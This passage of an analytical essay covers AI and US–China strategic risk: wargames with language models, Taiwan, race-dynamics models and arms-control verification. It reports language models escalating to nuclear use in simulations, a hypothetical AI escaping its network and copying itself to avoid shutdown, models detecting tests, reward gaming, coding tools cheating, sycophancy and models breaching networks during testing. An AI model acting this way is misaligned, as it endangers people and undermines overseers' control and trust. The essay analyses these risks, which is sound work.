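AI lets an army make more decisions of this kind. In November, Newsweek reported that Maven had helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many people would have worked on them at once, and planners had presumably prepared some in advance. But if the share of mistakes stays the same and the number of targets rises tenfold, the army will hit ten times as many buildings by mistake. In a war near China, one of those mistakes could kill Chinese soldiers or citizens, and Beijing might not believe it was an accident.

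### Language models as leaders in a crisis

Researchers have also asked what AI models would do if they made the decisions themselves. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the largest recent experiment. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

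In each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose simultaneously from thirty options, ranging from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, to imitate an accident or an unauthorised attack. The program showed the opposing model the action but did not indicate that it was accidental.

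Both sides made nuclear threats or similar signals in 95% of the games. Nuclear use was less common but still frequent. The table shows the share of each model's games in which that model reached each level.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached full strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
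| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column covers only three cases, so it should be read cautiously. Gemini chose full nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule escalated a choice that was already extreme.

After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly.

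GPT-5.2's games are especially useful for studying misjudgement because the model behaved differently under a deadline. In games without a deadline, it was cautious, used tactical nuclear weapons only 17% of the time and lost every match against the other models. When there was a deadline, it used them every time and won 75% of its matches. Its opponents had come to predict restraint. In one game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's repeated bluffing might conceal preparations for a real strike, but still predicted another threat and lost to a nuclear attack. An intelligence explosion could resemble a deadline for the side that is behind, because that side may expect to lose for good after a certain date. Payne cautions that each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so the games cannot completely separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

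Earlier experiments had similar results. Payne cites a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, in which several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. That same year, Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and national security experts the same crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended heavily on how the researchers worded the scenario.

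There are good reasons not to treat these games as forecasts. No state has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, despite many crises, so a game in which most players use them is missing something that restrains real leaders. The models had no cities to lose, and every match produced a winner, which gave them little reason to accept a bad compromise. The scenarios also pushed them towards certain arguments. Every game about a shift in power included reasoning that an opportunity might not return, but according to Claude's notes, that claim was already in the scenario. The study had only 21 games and no human players for comparison, and newer models have since replaced the ones Payne tested.

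A tired official could ask a language model for options during a crisis and receive a confident list that includes no concessions. This is a more realistic danger than a model deciding whether to start a war, which no government is known to allow. Payne's results are worrying for such a case. They also suggest testing language models used as military advisers with and without deadlines, because a model that seems safe when it has plenty of time may behave very differently under time pressure.

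### Why Taiwan is the likeliest flashpoint

A mistake is most dangerous where two nuclear powers already have forces close together and a dispute that both consider vital. Taiwan meets both conditions, and its chip factories make the dispute more important to both powers. China claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force. American law requires the United States to supply Taiwan with defensive weapons, but leaves open whether American forces would fight for it. Washington has kept this unclear for decades, to discourage China from attacking and Taiwan from declaring independence.

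That policy depends on each side guessing correctly how much the other would risk, and AI makes the guess harder. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all the leading AI chips, including those that Nvidia designs. It is building up production in Arizona, but most of its advanced factories are still in Taiwan. If American leaders thought that superintelligence was a year or two away, they might fight for those factories even if they would not have fought for the island before. Chinese leaders might not realise that the American position had changed.

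China might also see a blockade of Taiwan as a way to slow American AI without attacking the United States itself. The effect would be gradual. If the American stock of AI chips were doubling every year and a blockade stopped all deliveries, after a year American companies would have half the chips they would otherwise have had, but no fewer than on the day the blockade began. An intelligence explosion already running on those chips could continue. To slow American AI this way, China would therefore have to act early, when it was least sure that it needed to.

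The chip factories give both sides a reason for caution too. They are fragile and depend on foreign equipment and materials, so China could not expect to capture them in working order. Chinese industry also buys many of TSMC's less advanced chips. But China's reason for caution is weaker than it used to be, because American export controls already keep it from buying the best AI chips, so it would lose less if the factories stopped making them.

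Accidents have happened in the area before. In April 2001 an American surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China detained the 24 American crew members for eleven days before the two governments agreed on a carefully worded letter of regret. China has since held many large exercises around Taiwan. Some of them rehearse a blockade, and the first hours of a real blockade might look the same as a rehearsal.

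Suppose that one such exercise in fifty is cover for a real blockade. An AI warning system detects 95% of real blockades and raises a false alarm for 5% of harmless exercises. When it sounds an alarm, the chance of a real blockade is only about 28%, because harmless exercises are much more common. A president who hears that the system is 95% accurate may think the chance is 95% and send warships to keep the sea lanes open. Chinese commanders, perhaps with a warning system of their own, would then see an American fleet approaching during an exercise and have to decide whether it was about to attack.

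A similar chain of events could start elsewhere, such as in the South China Sea or on the Korean peninsula. But neither matters as much to the AI race, and a government already frightened about the race would find it harder to treat an incident near Taiwan as an accident.

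## How a race could end in disaster without a war

A race for advanced AI could end in disaster even if no government attacks another. Even if all the rivals want safe AI, each may take less care than it would working alone, because it fears finishing second. If one of them builds a dangerous AI as a result, the harm may also reach rivals that took more care.

### Teams that trade safety for speed

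*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. Whatever precautions the losers took, the winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

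A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, and all n teams have chosen the same level of safety. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing, because enmity only matters if the AI works. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case a disaster is now more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance at

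s = μ/(en),

or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. With μ = 1 and full enmity, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance is 80%. Each of the five is less likely to win, so it has less to lose from its own carelessness.

The table shows how the chance of disaster changes with what the teams know, according to the model's formulas. Here μ is 2, so differences in skill can matter up to twice as much as abandoning all precautions.

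| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

The race is more dangerous when every team knows how far ahead or behind it is, because a team can then gamble exactly when that helps it win. The leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. With full enmity and a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. With a lead of 1 or more, it can choose complete safety and still win, so the argument for a large lead is that it leaves room for caution.

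Extra teams make the outcome safer if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters enough. The weak teams then take the risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. When the importance of skill (μ) is 6 and enmity (e) is 0.5, the risk of disaster falls from about 2% with two teams to 0.5% with five. When skill matters little and enmity is low, the outcome can also be slightly safer if teams know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own.

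These results conflict with Sarah Kreps's case for visible progress. She wants rivals to see each other's AI so that they don't start a war by accident, but a developer who sees that a competitor is close behind could conclude that it doesn't have time for another month of testing. Openness could have both effects. However, the model leaves out one benefit of openness: rivals who can see each other's work may be able to agree to slow down. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can get in the way of such agreements.

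### When both countries accelerate

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reduce the race to two countries and one decision. Each country either keeps to a baseline pace or accelerates by moving resources away from managing risk. One of them is certain to develop AGI. The RAND model has four variables:

- A is the value of AGI to the country that develops it first.
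- B is its value to the other country, which adopts it later.
- x is the chance that a country at the baseline pace still finishes first when its rival accelerates. It is less than 0.5.
- c is the loss that both countries suffer if either accelerates, whether from misuse, loss of control or conflict between them.

Countries that choose the same pace have an equal chance of finishing first. A country that accelerates against a cautious rival raises its chance from 0.5 to 1 − x. The improvement is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B) to it, and it loses c. Each country therefore does better to accelerate, whatever the other does, when

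(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2. The left side is then 0.3 × 80 = 24. The table gives each country's average result for one value of c below that threshold and one above it.

| What the countries do | c = 10 | c = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 60 each | 60 each |
| One accelerates | 74 for it, 26 for the other | 44 for it, −4 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 20 each |

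When c is 10, a country that accelerates gets 74 instead of 60 if its rival is cautious, and 50 instead of 26 if its rival accelerates. Both therefore accelerate and get 50, although each would have got 60 if both had been cautious. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to be cautious won't last unless something changes the payoffs.

When c is 40, a country with a cautious rival gets 60 by showing restraint and 44 by accelerating, so mutual restraint is stable. Mutual acceleration is also stable, because a country whose rival accelerates gets 20 if it does the same and −4 if it holds back. Game theorists call this kind of coordination problem a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together, and Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay, describes nuclear deterrence in these terms.

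In the example, a country does better by holding back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will also hold back is greater than 24/c. That threshold is 60% when c is 40 and 24% when c is 100. A greater shared danger lowers the threshold, but it gives a country no reason to hold back if its rival is certain to accelerate, because both countries then suffer the loss anyway.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts many rounds, in which AGI has a fixed chance of arriving each round and both countries earn something from ordinary AI until it does. If each country sticks to one pace throughout and c is 10, mutual restraint is stable only if holding back earns a country more per round than accelerating alone. The difference has to exceed 0.14 if AGI has a 1% chance of arriving each round, and 14 if the chance is 50%. Restraint therefore becomes harder to maintain as AGI gets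 closer. Holding back may not earn more at all, since a company with a better model can usually sell more of it.

The model is most sensitive to how much worse coming second is than coming first. If B were 80 instead of 20, the gain from accelerating would fall from 24 to 6, and restraint could be stable even with c at 10. Abraham and colleagues mention evidence that China may care more about using AI widely than about developing the most advanced models. A country that expects to do well by adopting AI later has less reason to race.

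*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, starts from a harsher game, in which the United States and China would achieve the fastest economic growth by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that might come from an AGI breakthrough, repeated rounds of play and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, and each increases the pressure to compete. The result for repeated play is notable because repetition usually helps rivals to cooperate, since they can punish each other later.

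The result changes when Root includes dangers that accumulate and threaten both countries, such as misuse, AI with the wrong goals, and the spread of dangerous technology. These shared dangers could make cooperation rational, especially to keep the technology from spreading. As in the earlier RAND model, they can influence the countries' choices only if the countries recognise them.

### The "suicide region"

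*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the finance researcher David Tan, is much more pessimistic about shared danger. It describes two sides already close to deploying AGI. Let V be the value of AGI to the winner, π the chance that it is safe, D the loss to each side in a disaster and I the cost of deployment. If the winner takes everything, the side that deploys first can expect

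πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and the other side can expect −(1 − π)D. The expected loss from a disaster is the same in both, so it cancels out of the comparison. Deploying first beats coming second whenever V is greater than I/π, however terrible the disaster would be.

A side that looked only at its own gains and losses would want V to be greater than (I + (1 − π)D)/π before deploying, the same formula as for a nuclear first strike. Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region. Suppose AGI has an even chance of being safe, I is 1 and D is 100. The region then runs from 2 to 102. If V is 50, deploying brings an average loss of 26 and coming second brings one of 50, so each side rushes to deploy even though it expects a loss. If D is 1,000 instead, the region runs from 2 to 1,002.

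Even a side that refused to deploy at an expected loss to itself would deploy too early, because it would ignore the harm to the other side. Counting both sides' losses raises the required value from 102 to 202 in the first example, and that calculation still leaves out people in every other country.

A developer that considers itself more careful than its rival has an extra reason to hurry, which Tan calls a "saviour premium". The premium equals D multiplied by the difference between the developer's estimates of each AI's chance of being safe. If it gives its own AI a 50% chance and its rival's a 40% chance, the premium is 10 when D is 100 and 100 when D is 1,000. The people most afraid of a disaster may therefore be the most eager to finish first. If each developer thinks it is the more careful one, at least one is wrong, but both still have the extra reason to hurry.

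The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that if one side waits, its rival is sure to deploy an equally dangerous system. If the rival might also wait, and neither side gains or loses anything when both do, the size of the disaster matters a great deal. In the example with V at 50 and D at 100, waiting is better if the rival is more than 48% likely to wait too. With D at 1,000, the rival has to be only about 5% likely to wait.

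Tan's model and the one by Abraham and colleagues are therefore more similar than they look. In both, shared danger does not restrain a country whose rival is certain to go ahead. Tan says the RAND model describes the choice before a race begins, while his own describes a race in progress. He expects even a limited AI disaster to leave the race unchanged, because the winner would still take everything. But such a disaster might convince each government that the other was frightened enough to stop, and the shared danger could then restrain them both.

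The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* applies the idea to the present, claiming that the US and Chinese governments both know the technology is unsafe but fear losing the race more. A model of a race cannot establish what either government believes.

### Losing control of hastily built AI

Rendall and colleagues argued in October 2026 that a country racing to superintelligence faces three risks: its rival may still overtake it, it may provoke a war, and it may lose control of its own AI. The first two are familiar from earlier arms races. If the country loses control of its AI, it hardly matters who was ahead. A government worried mainly about being overtaken will hurry, which makes the loss of control more likely.

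Developers train AI partly by rewarding results they can measure, as a substitute for what they really want. Capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. Training also shapes a model's behaviour without revealing the reasons for it. A model may behave well in training because it shares its developer's aims or because good behaviour serves some other aim, and the difference may show only after deployment. Tests can miss this difference because the most advanced models can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour.

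An AI with the wrong aim could be dangerous without being hostile or conscious. Having more computing power and money makes almost any aim easier to achieve, and being shut down makes it harder. Miles Brundage, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, gives the example of an AI whose aim is to maximise mathematical understanding, and which breaks out of its developer's network so that nobody can interfere. If it had copied itself to other computers, switching off the original would not stop the copies.

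A race leaves less time to find such faults. Rendall and colleagues also expect it to take money and staff away from safety research, and to make the United States and China less willing to do that research together. Secrecy would make it harder for the public to debate the risks. During an intelligence explosion, a developer that insisted on human review of each step would fall behind one that let AI design the next AI. A fault could then pass from one generation of AI to the next before anyone noticed it.

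The number of developers also matters, because the least cautious one may determine the outcome. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Suppose only ten developers could build a dangerous system, and each had a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors were independent, there would be a 65% chance that at least one would go ahead.

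Experts disagree widely about how likely a loss of control is. In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence that year and concluded that nobody could be extremely confident either that such AI was a large threat to human survival or that it was no threat.

James Fearon gives the danger less weight, partly because he doubts that anyone can usefully define a superintelligence people can't yet imagine. Rendall and colleagues reply that something hard to imagine can still be likely. Viruses were hard to imagine before modern medicine, and biological warfare turned out to be a real threat. This is a good reason not to dismiss the danger, but it doesn't establish how large the danger is.

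### Weapons within more people's reach

In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that the main threat from AGI is wider access to weapons of mass destruction, together with what he calls mass subversion. Individuals and small groups could use AI to develop biological, chemical or radiological weapons, or to run campaigns that turn a society against itself. He considers this a greater danger than war between great powers.

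His confidence in nuclear deterrence doesn't extend to small groups. Unlike a government, a small group may have no territory to lose, may hide its part in an attack, or may not care what happens to its members.

So far, a lack of skill has protected people from many such groups. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists. It released anthrax in Tokyo in 1993 but killed no one, because it had used a harmless strain. Its 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people, but a better-made and better-delivered weapon could have killed far more.

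Brundage thinks advanced AI could supply much of the expertise that such groups lack. A model could do this without being the best in the world, and he expects good-enough models to spread faster than effective safeguards. Suppose a dangerous ability appears in one model, other developers release a freely available model with the same ability nine months later, and society needs two years from the first model to prepare vaccines and detectors. Society would then be exposed for fifteen months. Much would still depend on whether attackers could obtain materials and do the laboratory work, which is harder to learn from a computer.

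The risk that a weapon will be used depends heavily on how many people have access to it, even if almost none of them would use it. If ten governments each had a 0.1% chance of using a weapon in a given year, the chance that at least one would use it would be about 1%. If ten thousand groups had the weapon and each had a 0.01% chance of using it, the chance would be about 63%.

A race could give more people access to dangerous models. Developers in a hurry have less time to find out what a model can do before they release it, and they may put off expensive security that would stop thieves from copying it. A company that is behind may give its model away to win users. Governments that took the race very seriously might instead impose strict secrecy, which would keep dangerous models from terrorists but make rival governments more suspicious.

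Better control over AI would not solve this problem. A model that does exactly what its user wants is also more useful to a user who wants to kill people. Developers therefore have to make a model obedient and teach it whom and what to refuse. Anyone who steals the model or downloads its weights can try to remove those refusals.

### The evidence that competition erodes safety

Brundage argues that companies are already cutting corners. In their 2025 safety policies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each said it might relax its safeguards if competitors did so. This is good evidence that the companies expect competition to put pressure on safety, but it does not show that any of them has relaxed its safeguards for this reason.

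Brundage also points to how long companies test their models. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. By 2025, outside testers typically had a few days to a few weeks. Companies had become better at testing, which could explain some of the change. But Brundage thinks that if better testing explained all of it, companies would have fixed more of the easily discovered faults before release. OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o in 2025 because it flattered users too much, and people reported that coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code cheated on programming problems.

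Security has also lagged. Brundage cites RAND researchers who found that leading companies were years away from reliably protecting themselves against the most capable state hackers. Those companies expected to build extremely powerful AI within months or years. A hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI in 2023, and in 2024 American prosecutors charged a Chinese engineer with stealing AI trade secrets from Google.

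These examples make Brundage's case plausible but don't prove that competition is to blame. A company with no competitors might also release a faulty product, through carelessness or to earn revenue. Competition can improve the kinds of safety that customers notice, since few businesses would buy an AI agent that deleted their files. But competition gives companies much less reason to prevent harm to people who are not their customers, and both routes to disaster mainly involve such harm. Some companies have also slowed down voluntarily, as Anthropic did in late 2026.

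In the summer of 2026, AI models broke into outside computer networks while being tested. One of these incidents involved OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of the incidents as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules to obtain a reward. Testing is supposed to reveal dangerous behaviour before it does harm, but these models did harm during the tests. The incidents fell well short of a full loss of control, since people noticed and investigated them.

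These incidents are weaker evidence about racing. A patient developer could also have underestimated its model, and to prove that haste was responsible, we would need to know which precautions the developers had considered and skipped. OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face incident, and METR published its own investigation, so competition did not stop OpenAI from disclosing an embarrassing failure.

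### Whether there is a race at all

The models by RAND and Tan start with two competing countries, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to build superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the strict technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and China does not publicly talk or act as if it were trying to build superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people and organisations tied to the United States have constructed and promoted almost the whole story that China is seeking lasting dominance through superintelligence.

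Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which can gain from subsidies and lighter regulation if politicians believe the story. Rendall and colleagues compare these companies to earlier groups that had privileged information and exaggerated foreign threats for their own benefit. American policy has also been inconsistent with an all-out race. The US government has repeatedly loosened chip controls and allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 to China under certain conditions.

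However, Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said that his company's goal is AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, publicly set out a path to superintelligence. These companies' ambitions are not government policy, but the same is true of American companies' ambitions. China could also be running a secret programme, in which case its public statements would reveal little.

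Even if China is not racing, American talk of a race could persuade it to start. The effect depends on which of the RAND games the two countries are playing. In the prisoner's dilemma, both accelerate whatever they believe about each other. In the coordination game with c at 40, a country holds back if it thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to do the same. Suppose China's leaders put that chance at 70% and then hear American officials promise to do whatever it takes to win. If the promise lowers their estimate to 50%, they do better to accelerate.

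American companies would keep competing with each other even if China dropped out of the race, and most of Brundage's evidence comes from that competition. The United States government could regulate these companies without China's consent. But the Trump administration and other critics of regulation object that it would let competitors get ahead, as Rendall and colleagues point out.

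## What restraint and agreements could do, and how far they have got

A government that wants to avoid a war over AI, or a disaster without one, can slow the research that widens a lead, help rivals judge the lead correctly, make an attack less attractive, or keep an incident from escalating. Nearly every one of these measures can make another part of the problem worse.

| Measure | What it should prevent | How it could backfire |
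|---|---|---|
| Slower AI research | A small lead growing quickly | A rival that keeps going overtakes |
| Inspections and shared test results | Rivals misjudging who is ahead | A rival learns secrets, or learns that it is losing |
| Promises of restraint, shared benefits | Fear of how the leader will use its power | Shared technology makes a rival stronger |
| Protected data centres | Attacks on AI programmes | Rivals fear what they cannot see |
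| Hotlines | Accidents turning into wars | A government believes a false explanation |
| Common safety rules | Developers cutting corners | A developer that cheats gets ahead |

### Making an attack fail, costly or unnecessary

In a chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller describes three ways to avert an attack on an AI programme: making the attack likely to fail, making its consequences too severe for the attacker, and making it unnecessary. He also explains the problems with each.

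Protection works without threats or promises, but the defender bears its burdens in advance, including slower AI research. An AI programme depends on power lines, chip factories, software and people, and an attacker can pick whichever is still exposed. Protection also deters an attack only if the attacker loses something by trying. Suppose a successful attack is worth 100 to a state, and better defences reduce its chance of success to 5%. The average gain from an attempt is then 5, so the state would be deterred from a missile strike if launching it meant losing 10, but not from a cyberattack if that meant losing 1.

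Hiding facilities also makes a frightened rival suspect the worst. The most aggressive form of protection is to destroy the rival's means of attack first, which could start the war that the policy is meant to prevent.

Threatening retaliation is cheaper for the United States and China because both already maintain large armed forces. But threatening to hit the attacker's AI programme in return may not be enough, because a state that is losing the race might willingly sacrifice its own weaker programme to destroy the leader's. The defender would then have to threaten something worse, and the attacker may doubt that the defender would risk a war over damage to some servers.

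Some ways of making the threat of retaliation believable are themselves dangerous. A state could put data centres near cities, so that an attack would kill civilians and make retaliation more likely. Hendrycks and colleagues, who propose a scheme of deterrence by sabotage called MAIM, want data centres kept away from cities. A state could also announce exactly what would lead it to retaliate, but its rival might then feel safe doing anything short of that.

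A cyberattacker may also hope not to be identified. In the example, if the attacker would lose 20 from retaliation, the cyberattack stops being worthwhile once the attacker thinks it has more than a 20% chance of being identified and punished. Better methods of tracing attacks could therefore deter an attack that defences alone would not, and Mueller considers them desirable without reservation.

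A state can remove its rival's need to attack by making peace look better. Mueller gives the example of Japan, which attacked the United States in 1941 because its leaders were desperate about where peace was taking them, even though Japan was likely to lose the war. Chinese leaders who expected a decisive defeat in AI might feel the same. To reassure them, the United States could offer joint research, technology exchanges or more openness about its plans. Even a group of allied countries that excluded China might reassure Beijing a little, if Beijing expected the allies to restrain Washington.

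Reassurance is slow, because governments judge each other more by what they have done than by what they say. It works best when the benefits continue for as long as the other side behaves well. If the United States supplied China with computing power and renewed the supply each year, for instance, China would have more reason to keep the peace than if it received a single large gift. But China could use that computing power to develop cyber weapons.

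A state has to choose between protecting itself fully and staying vulnerable enough to reassure its rivals. But quite a few measures cause little conflict between the three approaches. One is spare capacity, such as a backup data centre, which can't be used to attack a rival. Mueller also advises the leading state not to exaggerate the military power that AGI would bring. That would require almost no sacrifice, but AI companies influence public expectations more than the government does, and talk of enormous power helps them attract investors.

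### Three strategies, and the speed of progress they assume

Michael Mazarr of RAND calls his alternative to MAIM "Resilient Equilibrium". It starts with formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI programmes. Mazarr accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough, so he adds three other elements:

- Each country would watch the other's progress closely, and also look out for misuse and for AI escaping control.
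- It would keep investing in AI so that it never fell decisively behind.
- It would become much more resilient, by dispersing and protecting its AI facilities, securing its power and water systems, and preparing to keep working after an attack.

Resilience is the most important part. Mazarr wants each side to be sure it could survive an attack and retaliate, so that neither could expect to get away with one.

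Mazarr's strategy depends on progress being gradual and uneven. In that case the main danger is a series of separate harms, such as a terrorist group using AI to design a pathogen, and few of them would come from the other great power. In early 2026 he thought the first serious cases might be only months away. That summer, models broke into outside networks during testing, which fit his expectation fairly well.

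Gradual progress would also make the promises easier to keep. In Fearon's model of preventive war, a declining state has no reason to attack when power shifts in small enough steps. If an intelligence explosion shifted power in one large step, a promise not to attack would be hardest to keep just when it mattered most. Mazarr's strategy also does little to stop a race, because both countries would keep investing to stay level. It includes work on keeping AI under control and would protect people from some of the results of hasty development, but it would not require either country to slow down.

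RAND has published two other strategies that try to avoid relying on a single forecast. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop defences against the weapons that a rival's AI might produce, rather than try to win the race or slow it. The aim is to avoid disaster whatever course AGI takes, and the strategy is modelled on the developments that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable.

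Rideout depends on defences keeping up with new weapons, whenever AGI arrives. If each new weapon takes nine months to counter, a rival that introduces one a year leaves the defender exposed for nine months out of every twelve. If the rival introduces one every three months, the defender always faces three weapons it cannot yet stop. The defender's own AI would shorten the nine months, but probably by less if the defence needed new hardware.

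The other strategy, called "Freedom of Action", is based on the view that nobody knows enough yet to choose a course. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises it as spending money now to keep options open. The United States would invest in AI safety, learn to monitor advanced AI and computing power at home and abroad, modernise its security agencies, and prepare emergency plans. It would also develop the technology to verify agreements before any are made.

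RAND describes seven courses the country might eventually take. They range from letting markets drive rapid progress, through developing superintelligence jointly with China, to a verified global halt. The bleakest is to build isolated settlements where some people could survive if everything else failed. Which course makes sense depends on five unknowns:

- how close AI is to becoming too dangerous to be worth its benefits
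- whether people and advanced AI can coexist
- whether countries can agree to hold back
- whether one country can gain a decisive advantage
- whether force or technology controls can suppress a rival's programme.

Going alone may be sensible if a decisive advantage is possible and the United States could keep it. If suppression is impossible, a country that holds back has no protection against one that doesn't.

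This is a reasonable response to so much uncertainty, but the options will not stay open indefinitely. A global halt gets harder with every data centre that companies build, and some of the unknowns may be resolved only when it is too late to change course. Keeping every option open could also frighten China. One of the seven courses is for the United States to lead in AI and suppress all other AI programmes, and another is to stop its own most advanced work and destroy foreign programmes if necessary. Chinese planners who saw American agencies preparing for both would have little reason to assume that the United States would choose cooperation.

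Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks current American policy mostly follows the market-driven course. He compares it to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes.

### Why AI is hard to inspect

An agreement to limit AI is of little use if a state can break it unnoticed. In another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that two features of AI put it in a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian AI look alike, so an inspector has to look closely to tell them apart. AI is also spread throughout the economy and the armed forces, so a close inspection reveals a great deal unrelated to the agreement.

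Nuclear technology is easier to inspect because it is more isolated from a country's other technology. An inspector at a nuclear power station learns little about the country's tanks and aircraft. An inspector checking what a large AI model is for might need to see its algorithms, its training data and how people use it, which could expose weaknesses in the country's defences and a company's most valuable secrets. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

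They expect AI to make other weapons harder to identify too. A network of drones that monitors crops could be changed slightly to look for troops. A self-steering cargo ship could carry hidden missiles, and it would have no crew quarters to identify it as a warship. Converting civilian equipment to military use once took months, and they think AI could reduce this to hours.

But governments can make weapons easier to tell apart from other technology. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union launched long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put their missiles in hardened underground silos to protect them, and kept their space rockets above ground, where they could carry heavier loads. This made the missiles easy to distinguish from the space rockets, although neither government did it to help inspectors.

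Vaynman and Volpe want the leading states and companies to do something similar deliberately, by forming what they call an AI cartel. Its members would give military AI features that civilian AI lacks, such as a digital watermark, special chips or separate networks, and would audit each other's systems. Countries outside the cartel would have to adopt the same standards to buy advanced military AI. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports, already works roughly this way.

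Companies might join the cartel for commercial reasons. The American chemical industry supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost it $600 million a year. AI companies that want military contracts would have a similar reason to accept the cartel's rules.

The proposal has two weaknesses. First, a watermark identifies only the systems that a state chooses to mark, so inspectors trying to catch a cheat would still face the original problem of finding military AI among all the civilian AI. Second, an intelligence explosion would probably begin in a company's research department, with models that count as civilian, so the cartel's rules might not cover it even if they worked perfectly.

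Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge in a note that the cartel would work only if cheating brought a small and brief advantage, and if the first country to reach AGI could not use it to eliminate its rivals. They expect the major powers to reach each milestone at nearly the same time, and everyone to hear about it. An intelligence explosion could make all of this untrue. If research moved at ten times the old pace, a state that cheated undetected for six months would gain what used to be five years of progress. The faster AI improved, the sooner inspectors would have to detect cheating to limit this advantage. If they caught the state after one month, it would gain ten months of progress.

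### Counting the chips

Advocates of verification reply that inspectors can start by checking hardware, without examining the models. The most advanced AI needs many thousands of specialised chips. A handful of factories make these chips, and running them takes a great deal of electricity. Mauricio Baker's 2023 study *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* argues that, with enough preparation, verifying limits on this kind of AI development need not be harder than verifying nuclear agreements was.

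This is a good answer to part of the dead-zone argument, because an inspector can count chips without seeing any code. Vaynman and Volpe say that AI lacks the bottlenecks that make some technologies easy to control, and point out that DeepSeek built competitive models despite American export controls. But TSMC still makes nearly all the leading AI chips. Inspectors could make a good start with its records, though they would also need access to China's own chip factories.

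Counting chips becomes less useful as AI training methods improve. Suppose a country declares a million chips, another 30,000 are missing from the records, and a forbidden training run needs 100,000. The missing chips are too few for the run. If better methods halve the number needed each year, the run needs only 25,000 chips after two years, and the missing chips are enough. If AI made research ten times faster, the same drop could take about ten weeks. The limits would have to become stricter over time, and the counts more accurate.

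Counting chips also cannot show whether they are serving customers or running automated research. Researchers have proposed chips that would record enough about their computations for an inspector to check them without seeing the model. These chips would have to resist tampering by their owners, and China would have to trust that an American design had no backdoor. Governments could develop and test this technology now, without agreeing on any limits, which would shorten the delay if they later wanted a treaty.

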